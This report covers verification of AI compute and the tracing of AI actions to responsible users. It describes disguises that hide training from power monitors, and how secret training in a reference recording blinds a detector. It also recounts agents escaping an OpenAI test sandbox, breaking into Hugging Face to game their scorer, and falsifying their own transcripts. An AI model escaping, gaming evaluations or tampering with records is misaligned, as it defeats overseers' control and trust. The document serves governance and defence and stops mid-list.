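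Suppose the 3,000 chips in the earlier example each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 96 days, they could do 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at full utilisation and 10²⁵ at 40%. The developer declares only 8 × 10²⁴ and claims that its software was inefficient and reached only 32%, so the declared work kept every chip busy for the whole 96 days. If the verifier can't rule out 32%, it has to accept this explanation. A developer whose real figure is 40% could then use the entire cluster for undeclared work for 19 days without being detected.

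The smallest violation that the verifier can detect therefore depends on the gap between the lowest utilisation it finds believable and the highest that the developer could achieve:

| Plausible utilisation | Work that can stay hidden | Time on all 3,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 38–40% | 5 × 10²³ operations | 5 days |
| 32–40% | 2 × 10²⁴ operations | 19 days |
| 20–50% | 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations | 58 days |

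The same percentage of hidden work amounts to more computation at a bigger site. With 100,000 chips and a plausible range of 32–40%, a developer could hide the work of 20,000 chips, enough to finish an unreported run of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks.

The verifier could close the gap by assuming that every developer reaches the best possible utilisation, but then poor engineering would look like cheating. An honest developer at 32% would have 19 days it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the utilisation achievable in practice for each workload and, if necessary, helping the developer reach it. They expect external measurements to work best for rules that can tolerate a relatively small fraction of undeclared computation.

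### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable might help detect undeclared computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from NVIDIA's A100 chip to calculate how much hidden work such a meter could not rule out.

The meter measures only total energy, which includes declared work, hidden work and overhead such as idle current. The energy per operation also varies with the number format and the values being processed, because multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. In a 16-bit format, an operation on the A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A cheater can do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work.

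An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the declared work takes up 42% of that, the worst case is as follows:

1. The difference between the most and least expensive version of the declared work is about 143 watts.
2. Uncertainty about the overhead adds 41 watts, for a total of 184.
3. A hidden operation in an 8-bit format can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, so 184 watts would pay for about 361 trillion of them a second.

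The hidden work would then equal 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. This is possible because an A100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

A real program may not be able to reach all of these extremes at once, so Kimpson and colleagues also tried to cheat on an actual chip. They matched the total energy of an honest run while doing hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. On the 3,000 chips in the example, the same share would be about 10²⁵ operations, enough for a notifiable training run. That probably overstates the danger, because the hidden work used 8-bit arithmetic, which they don't consider a viable way to train a frontier model from scratch. If the hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.66, which is still far too high for a meter to be a sufficient check alone.

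The verifier can lower the worst case to 0.34 by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware to measure its energy use, but only if it also knows the clock speed of the developer's chips. Nobody has a deployable way to measure that from outside, and without it the figure stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues lower the worst case to 0.059 by also assuming that the chip stays warm and that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two pieces of a real language model that they tested. On the example cluster, even 0.059 would allow about 1.5 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations. The researchers took their readings from the chip's built-in energy counter. A separate meter would also pick up cooling and power-conversion losses, which would add uncertainty.

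### Telling training from inference

Power draw is a side channel, a physical trace that reveals something about a computation, and it is a better guide to the kind of work than to the amount. Inference only runs data through the model. A training step also works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then an optimiser updates the weights. This update spends most of its time waiting for memory, so the chip's power draw briefly dips.

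Workload classification uses signals such as power consumption, network traffic and chip activity to recognise what a machine is doing. In an early result that Ansari cites, software trained on these signals from an MIT supercomputer identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But the users of that machine had no reason to hide anything, and Ansari notes that nobody had systematically tested the method against people who did.

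In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the counters built into NVIDIA GPUs once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the work. Their classifier averaged 98.2% accuracy across twenty ways of disguising training but detected the hardest one only 42.6% of the time. The operator's own software reads these counters, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings and make the classifier useless.

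An external sensor avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used an NVIDIA H200, one of the GPUs with measuring instruments that Amodo hosts for security researchers. They clamped a Rogowski coil, which senses current through its magnetic field, around the GPU's power cables. From five-second recordings of seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI tasks, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

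They then disguised training in four ways that slowed it, broke it up or mixed it with inference. To imitate a verifier facing an unfamiliar trick, they tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the hardest. Adding a rule that detects the dip during the weight update raised detection under the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The four disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%.

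### The November 2026 experiment

A classifier of this kind learns what training looks like, so it may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the opposite approach, in which the verifier records the operator's declared work and treats anything that looks different as suspicious. The verifier needs no examples of cheating to build this detector.

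Kimpson also used an H200 hosted by Amodo, with a coil on its auxiliary power supply that took about 200,000 readings a second. He recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. All of the AI work used one small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Other runs contained undisguised training and non-AI calculations.

He represented hidden training in five ways. In two of them, training either took turns with inference on the GPU or ran alongside it, using the capacity that inference left free. The other three altered the timing of the training steps, padded the training or lowered the chip's power limit.

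The detector cut the recordings into five-second windows and scored how much each one differed from the declared work. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate declared set would score above it. The detector flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference, and at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other disguises. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of answer-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

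For continuous monitoring, he set the monitor to raise an alarm when three windows out of five were flagged. During declared inference on the test day, he ran bursts of training that lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 complete bursts, typically within 3 seconds, although an alarm was already active when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

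Nearly all of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The test day included less than half an hour of answer generation, so short a period that a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour could still have produced none. If a large site had 3,000 GPUs, each with its own probe, even one false alarm per probe every 8.8 hours would send inspectors about 340 false alarms an hour.

Kimpson's figure of at least 99.9% and the earlier 95% measure different things. The 95% is an average over ordinary jobs, but a cheat will pick whichever disguise the detector handles worst. A verifier therefore needs to know the lowest detection rate across all disguises, including those nobody has tried yet. Kimpson's figure is stronger evidence because his detector had not been trained on any of the disguises. However, he did not adapt the disguises to the detector or include the one that had worked best in the two earlier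 studies.

His method gives the operator another target to attack, because the verifier has to make the reference recordings on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which any inspector would notice. Secret training during the recording is more dangerous. Adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows that set the threshold reduced detection of the hardest disguise to zero without causing extra alarms, so the monitor appeared to be working.

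Kimpson recommends supervising the recording and spreading it over several days, since a monitor based on a short recording from one day flagged 29% of honest answer generation on other days. He also recommends testing the monitor with known training. That training has to resemble a hidden job, because the corrupted monitor still caught ordinary training more than 99% of the time.

The study was also limited in scale. Kimpson used one GPU and one model, whereas a commercial service may run many models under changing load and would have to record every kind of work it declares. The coil missed the current that the GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board. Kimpson tested detection of most of the disguises on the same data he had used to develop the method. Only the false-alarm rates and the results for continuous monitoring come from new recordings. An alarm shows only that the GPU did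 something undeclared, which could be a harmless calculation.

### One meter for the whole site

Putting a probe on every GPU would require thousands of devices, and developers have reason to resist them because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, attackers have used similar signals to recover the structure and weights of models. A slower meter at the site's main power supply would be cheaper and less intrusive. During a large training run, the power draw there rises and falls about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate together and then use less power while they exchange results. Chatbot requests arrive irregularly and don't produce this pattern.

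The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so looking for one fixed frequency fails. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a technique from sonar that follows a wandering tone. In their simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

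Of the eight simulated disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the verifier still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, it also increased the computation needed for the same result by 93–267%. A developer could still use this disguise, but the run would need more chips or more time, and either would make it easier to find by other means.

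These results are promising, but they come entirely from simulated power readings. Other work with a similar cycle also triggers the detector. The method is most useful where an operator has declared only inference. If the operator has declared a large training run, the verifier already expects a rhythm in the power readings and has to detect any extra work through the compute accounts, reruns or network records.

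### Data centres nobody declared

The methods that can find an unknown site depend mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size at which each method stops working, measured in H100 chips or their equivalent. A site with 10,000 such chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW).

*Satellite and thermal imagery.* The best clue to a data centre in satellite images is its cooling equipment. A 10 MW site needs large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, which look out of place beside a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. An open-source classifier by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and none below. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Infrared cameras can detect the heat, but a hospital with similar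 chillers gives off similar heat. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures from more angles, though a government can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records can help reveal undeclared data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is few enough to investigate individually. Above 0.1 MW (about 100 chips), there are 10,000 to 30,000, hidden among millions of businesses with similar demand. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has 137 known ones. This method requires utilities to hand over their records, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them.

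*Chip sales.* Sales records can show that somebody owns chips without showing where the chips are. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a named company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million, enough for more than 300 clusters of 3,000 chips. Records from other suppliers may help, since a data centre needs much specialised equipment besides chips.

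*Human sources.* Employees, builders and suppliers may know about a site that nobody could identify from images. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose letting employees check their employer's declarations against what they have seen at work, and meet the verifier regularly in private. This is one of the few methods that could start quickly. It works less well if a government uses a small, closely watched team, or if AI takes over much of the engineering.

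| Method | Size of site it can find, without deliberate hiding | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal imagery | About 10,000 chips or more | Sites of 1,000 chips with ordinary cooling equipment |
| Aircraft and drones | 10,000 chips, sometimes 1,000 | Sites of 100 chips, and anything under closed airspace |
| Electricity records | 100,000 chips, and some sites of 1,000 to 10,000 | Sites of 100 chips, and those that generate their own power |
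| Chip sales records | No fixed size, because they identify owners | The location of the chips, and chips with no known owner |
| Human sources | No fixed size | Small sites with few, loyal staff |

The 3,000 chips in the example could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in 96 days, and they would draw only about 3 MW, so satellites would probably miss the site. A site with 1,000 chips would need about 290 days, and one with 100 nearly eight years. The most worrying sites for a rule at this threshold are therefore those with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 chips, though splitting a run over several sites would make each of them smaller.

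Deliberate hiding makes all the methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could confidently rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Their 10 MW limit for satellites depends on one classifier, so smaller sites may be detectable too. Hiding can also create new evidence. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which would escape satellites but might require help from one of the few companies that know how to build one. A developer could also hide chips in an extra room at a declared site. Nuclear inspectors look for such rooms by comparing a building with its plans during construction, and AI inspectors could do the same.

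Koopmanschap and Barten expect new chips to be easier to track, because a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when an agreement begins. Any chips they missed would remain a danger, but the hidden stock could not grow.

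## Tying an AI system's actions to a responsible user

Even a verifier that has found every data centre may not know who told an AI agent to break into a server. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. To find out who is responsible, an investigator has to trace the break-in back from the server through several companies' records.

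The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems without anyone telling them to.

### From the log to the person

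Suppose a company discovers that somebody has copied private files from its server. The trail back to a person has six links:

| Link | Record needed | Who holds it | How long it lasts | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Log of the time, the account used and the sender's network address | The server's owner | The owner decides | The intruder uses somebody else's account or deletes the log |
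| Network address | Record of which machine had the address at that time | Internet or cloud provider | Depends on the provider and national law | The traffic came through a relay, or many machines share the address |
| Cloud account | Rental record connecting the machine to a customer | Cloud provider | Billing records usually outlast records of single connections | The customer is a reseller, or an intruder has taken over the customer's machine |
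| Agent session | Transcript of the agent's steps and tool calls | Whoever operates the agent | The operator decides, and a temporary machine may lose its logs when it shuts down | Many agents share one credential, or the transcript is false |
| Model version | Record of which model answered, ideally with a hash of its weights | Whoever runs the model | The operator decides | The record contains only a product name, or the wrong one |
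| Person or company | Identity check, contract or signed delegation | Cloud company, model company or employer | Usually the life of the account and some time afterwards | The documents are false, or nobody gave the instruction |

The trail is complete only until the first of its records is deleted. If the internet provider deletes its address records after 30 days, a company that discovers an intrusion after two months can trace it only as far as an address, even if everybody else keeps records for years. No single rule sets how long records must be kept for all six links. The EU AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but many general-purpose agents will probably fall outside that category.

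In July, the early links led to the wrong people. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Through an application that required no login, they also worked from a machine that an unrelated customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. An investigator who stopped at the cloud account would have accused that customer.

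Hugging Face got further because it recovered some of the agents' logs from the rented machine while stopping the intrusion. According to the company's account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), its investigators used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which they matched with the logs of its own platform. This showed in detail what the agents had done, but it didn't identify the model or its operator.

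### Nine days in July

Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its own data.

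On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research network. Its staff found that agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account on another company's service. When OpenAI reported the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered its own role. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

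Attribution therefore took nine days from the first theft of data and four from Hugging Face's announcement, but only about one from OpenAI's alert. OpenAI says the activity that triggered the alert targeted its own infrastructure and played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had no reason to investigate.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to the same evaluation but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that somebody had gained administrator access to the server that supplied the agents with software. OpenAI could connect activity inside its network to a particular evaluation fairly quickly, but it took much longer to connect the evaluation to a victim outside.

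The older records were useful too. OpenAI's timeline goes back to 20 April, three months before the two companies compared notes. Thirty days of logs would have been enough to make the connection, but OpenAI would have lost its record of May, when agents first started leaving each other messages and found a way onto the internet.

The link to an agent session was complicated because no single session carried out the attack. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents found credentials and others used them. The next link led to two models, an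 unreleased research model that did most of the work and GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these agents belonged to OpenAI. If agents working for different customers of a commercial service cooperated this way, tracing an attack could lead to hundreds of people, most of whom would know nothing about it.

Hugging Face had inferred from its side that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. The transcripts led Wijk and colleagues to conclude instead that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

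Identifying the operator did not settle who was to blame. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that also escaped. He adds that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Four days of uncertainty could be dangerous in such a case.

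### Identity checks on customers

Banks have to check who their customers are, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for American cloud companies with foreign customers. A cloud company would collect a customer's name, address and payment details, compare them with documents or a company register, and ask who ultimately owns the business. Companies that sell access to AI models can run the same checks on their users.

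The checks are easiest to justify for large amounts of computing. The training run in the earlier example uses 3,000 chips for 96 days, or 6.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A cloud company has few customers of this size and can afford to investigate each one. The rules on renting chips to companies headquartered in China already require operators to know whom they serve. The duty to check customers has to apply to resellers too, because the cloud company may never meet the resellers' customers.

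An agent session that ends in a break-in may cost only a few dollars, so a model company would have to check every small account to cover such sessions. The check would still identify only the account holder. It would have contributed almost nothing in July, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and the outside accounts they used belonged to other people.

### Credentials for agents and their principals

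Much of the software in a company already has accounts and keys of its own. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that these machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. They warn that accountability can get lost whenever one agent passes work to another. A chain of signed credentials can prevent this. Suppose an employee called Anna wants an agent to pay some invoices:

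1. Anna signs in to her employer's identity system and gives the agent its task.
2. The system signs a credential for the agent. It names Anna and the agent, contains the agent's public key, allows payments of up to €5,000 from one account, and expires in an hour.
3. The agent gives one invoice to a helper agent. It signs a narrower credential that covers only this invoice and includes a hash of its own credential.
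4. The helper sends both credentials to the bank with the payment order. The bank checks the signatures and asks the helper to sign a random number, so a thief who has copied only the credentials cannot use them.
5. The bank stores both credentials with the payment. An auditor can later follow them from the helper to the first agent and then to Anna.

Parts of this already exist as specifications. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* specifies signed cards that identify agents. It also limits permissions to a particular action and resource, and lets an administrator withdraw them. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, divides the problem into identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust, though such drafts have no official standing. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that a division of the US standards institute NIST started a project on agent identity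 in 2026, and they expect official American standards to follow.

OpenAI's arrangement before the incident was much cruder. Many of its research workloads shared one credential for the software server, so the credential could not show which agent had done what. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July.

Individual credentials would have made OpenAI's investigation easier, but an agent that breaks into someone else's system won't present its real credential there. If OpenAI had blocked all outgoing internet traffic that lacked a credential and logged each connection, the agent would have had to present one to reach the internet. OpenAI could then have searched the log on 16 July for connections to Hugging Face, and possibly linked the break-in to its agents four days earlier than it did. But the agents escaped through flaws in the software that controlled their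 access, so they might have got around this check too.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An operator can make a log tamper-evident by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. If somebody changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501. The operator could still recompute the hashes in every later entry, so it also has to deposit the latest hash with an outsider regularly, perhaps every hour. It can then make undetectable changes only to entries added since the last deposit.

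This protects only the entries in the log. Khare, a developer who built the logging tool AgentTrace, warns that an intact record can still be incomplete, because no logging tool can record an event that never reaches it. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), another draft, proposes a common format for signed records of agents' conversations that auditors can check afterwards, but it would have the same limit.

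The entries may also be false from the start. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, because they expected the scorer to read them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the examples that the investigators saw were small. By 13 July, the agents had not found a way to alter older entries. A hash chain would have helped against that, but it would also have preserved the false commands. To find false commands, an investigator has to compare the transcript with a log that the agent can't reach, such as the victim's.

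Outsiders also have to trust the operator. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to get complete transcripts and to be able to rerun the models involved. If the operator has deposited hashes of its transcripts all along, investigators can also check that nobody has edited or removed transcripts since then.

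### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) combines several of these ideas in one signed file that describes what an agent ran and which tools it called. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance of TRACE.

PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the specification's page in the public library of Python packages, includes a complete sample record and describes each field as "independently verifiable". Whether a signed field is true still depends on who supplied it. The last column below follows from how attestation works:

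| Field | What it contains | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| runtime | Type of chip, measurement of the software, address for reference values | The hardware |
| cnf | Public key of the workload | The hardware, if the chip's report includes the key |
| eat_profile, iat | Version of the format and time of issue | The software that writes the record |
| subject | Name of the workload, such as a payments agent | The operator's identity system |
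| model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | The operator's software, or the provider of a hosted model |
| policy | Hash and version of the rules, and whether the software enforces them | The measured software, if an audit shows that it applies them |
| data_class | A label, such as "confidential" | The operator |
| tool_transcript | Hash of the tool calls, and how many there were | The measured software, for calls that pass through it |
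| build_provenance | Who compiled the software, and its hash | The build service |
| appraisal | A verdict on the evidence, and who gave it | The named verifier |
| transparency | Address of an entry in a public log | The registry that runs the log |

The hardware directly supports only the runtime field and perhaps the key. An auditor who has reviewed the measured software can place some trust in the values that software calculates, such as the number of tool calls. The rest depends on the operator or other organisations.

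The sample contains an error. Its time of issue, given as a count of seconds, converts to 23 June 2025, but the address of its public log entry contains the date 23 June 2026. The error is harmless in an illustration, but a real record with the same error could still have a valid signature. The model field also needs care. The sample names one of Anthropic's Claude models, and a customer that uses such a model over the internet never holds its weights, so it has to take the hash from the provider.

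The *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the American research organisation MITRE, separates evidence about the platform, the installed software and the software's behaviour while it runs. Attribution depends mostly on evidence of behaviour, which hardware supports least. In the TRACE record, the policy field may correctly show that the software was set to enforce its rules even while an agent gets around them through an unknown flaw. Somebody who has extracted a chip's attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack, could also forge the hardware fields.

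No field in the sample names a person. The subject field identifies software, so the operator needs another record that connects that software to Anna. Her signed credential could provide this connection if the record included the credential's hash.

TRACE is also at an early stage. The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so the count is weak evidence of use. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the Coalition for Secure AI, the group they had named as host of the technical work.

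In its announcement, OPAQUE (2026) used the July incident to argue for TRACE. Such records could have helped investigators establish which software and rules OpenAI had loaded, but they would not have helped Hugging Face on 16 July because it could not tell whose records to request.

An earlier comparison of records would have saved more time than any of these tools. Hugging Face could have published hashes of the stolen credentials with its announcement without exposing them, because such credentials are too long and random for outsiders to guess. Any AI company could then have hashed the credentials in its own agents' files and looked for a match. OpenAI's agents had been posting credentials on a message board inside its network since 10 July. This method needs no new hardware, but somebody has to run the search. An alert before the breach would have been better still. OpenAI says the monitoring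 of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its staff more than a day beforehand, though this is the company's own judgement in hindsight.

### The case against identifying users

People ask AI models about illnesses, debts and legal trouble. If a company stores these conversations with a copy of the user's passport, a thief can steal both and a government can demand them. Fear of this may stop people from asking. Some people, such as an employee drafting a complaint about an employer or a dissident preparing a leaflet, also have good reasons to write anonymously.

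Identity checks cost small users the most relative to what the checks protect. A $2 check is negligible for a customer with a $14 million training run, but it is 40% of the monthly bill of someone who spends $5. People without accepted documents may lose access altogether.

Checks can also point to the wrong person. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and their owners had nothing to do with the intrusion. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. Criminals would have more reason to steal accounts if every account led to a verified person. Investigators should therefore treat an account holder's name as a lead and look for other evidence.

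Limiting full checks to large customers and risky functions would address much of this. Verification can also benefit users. Filters on commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's investigators because their requests contained real attack commands. According to The Record, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive safety filters after the incident.

For everyone else, a credential can prove something about a user without revealing their name. Blind signatures are one way to do this. In a toy version of the signature scheme, each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 55. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 27th power, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it to see whether the original number comes back. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

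1. Anna shows her identity card to the issuer. She privately chooses a serial number, 7, and a random number, 3. She multiplies 7 by 3³, which gives 189, and sends the issuer the remainder, 24.
2. The issuer signs 24 and returns 29 without ever seeing the 7.
3. Anna removes her random number from the result. She needs a number that leaves 29 when she multiplies it by 3, and 28 does, since 3 × 28 = 84. This is her signature.
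4. She gives the model company 7 and 28. The company cubes 28, gets 21,952, and finds a remainder of 7, so the signature is valid.

The company now knows that the issuer checked somebody. If many people use the same issuer, the company and the issuer can't identify Anna even by comparing records. The company can ban serial number 7 after misuse, but nobody can trace the number to her, so the method suits age limits better than attribution.

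Group signatures suit attribution better. Any verified user can sign, and the model company can tell only that a verified user signed, but a separate key can reveal which one. An identity provider and a court could each hold half of that key, so neither could identify anyone alone. This protects users if the company tries to identify them or its data leaks, but it gives much less protection to a dissident whose government controls both the court and the identity provider.

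### A model on somebody's own machine

When someone downloads a model and runs it at home, most of the evidence linking its actions to them is lost, because no model company has an account or a transcript. Unless the model's output carries a watermark, only the user knows which version is running and whether anyone has altered it. A TRACE record exists only if the user chooses to make one. OPAQUE argues that such records can prove that an approved open-weight model ran unmodified, which is useful to a hospital that has to satisfy an auditor, but someone using a model to commit a crime has no reason to produce one.

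When someone misuses a downloaded model, investigators still have the victim's log and the network address. If the agent connects directly, the internet provider can identify the subscriber, but if it goes through somebody else's machine, as OpenAI's agents did, the address leads to the wrong customer. Investigators then have to rely on the user's mistakes, payment records or seized computers. If the user rents chips, there is also a cloud account. Checks on customers by computing providers are therefore more useful against misuse of downloaded models than checks by model companies, at least until the model fits on hardware that people have at home.

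Services can partly protect themselves by refusing agents that have no valid credentials. A bank can do this for payments, where the agent needs the bank's cooperation, but refusing doesn't help against an agent that breaks in. If a private person had run the same agents on a downloaded model in July, Hugging Face would have had much the same logs, but no company would have called on 20 July with matching credentials.

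## Tying outputs to the model that made them

When no company provides matching logs, investigators may still have the output, such as an image, a recording or a page of text. A company can attach a signed record of where a file came from, or hide a statistical pattern called a watermark in the content while the model generates it. Investigators can also look for a model's fingerprint, the traits of its behaviour or weights that distinguish it from other models. None of these methods identifies the user, so investigators need account and session records for that.

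### Signed provenance data

The main standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the industry group that publishes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The public usually sees it under the name Content Credentials. For an AI image, it works as follows:

1. The generator hashes the finished image.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as which tool made it, when, and whether AI was involved. The manifest includes the hash.
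3. The company signs the manifest with its private key. A certificate links the matching public key to the company.
4. If somebody edits the image in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a description of the edit and signs again.
5. A viewer's software checks the signatures, hashes the image again and compares the result with the manifest.

A valid manifest proves that the holder of a particular key made the statements in it about a file. Like any signature, it does not prove that the statements are true. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating a signature as assurance that the signed information is accurate. As *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out, trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. A camera that supports C2PA will also sign a genuine record for a photograph of a screen showing a fake picture.

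The file's protection also has a gap. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard guarantees only that it will detect changes outside an "exclusion range", a set of positions in the file that the hash skips. Someone can alter data inside that range and the file will still pass the check.

Removing a manifest is much easier than forging one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding (saving the file in another format or at another quality) and most uploads among the things that strip it. Removal can also be accidental. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that OpenAI's video tool Sora kept the credentials when a user pressed the download button, but that right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

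A missing manifest is therefore almost no evidence either way. A platform that treated every file without one as suspicious would suspect nearly every photograph from an older camera. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) favours a watermark as a backup. The watermark carries only a little information, but it may survive a screenshot and lead the viewer to a full copy of the record stored elsewhere.

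### What platforms do with it

The Washington Post tested platforms with an AI-generated video and found that none kept the Content Credentials or let users see them. Platforms can read the data on upload and show their own label instead, but they do so unreliably. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms in October 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%).

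Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Many of the failures came from companies using different signals. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), by IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news photographs, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But Meta marks its images with a different metadata field, which Instagram sometimes recognised and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Companies could fix this fairly quickly by agreeing on formats, but people could still remove the data on purpose.

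### Biasing the choice of words

Plain text has no file to hold a manifest, so the mark has to be in the words. The best-known method, KGW (after the initials of its inventors), changes how the software picks each token:

1. The software hashes the previous token together with a secret key. The result divides the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, here of equal size.
2. The model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the scores of all green tokens.
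3. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

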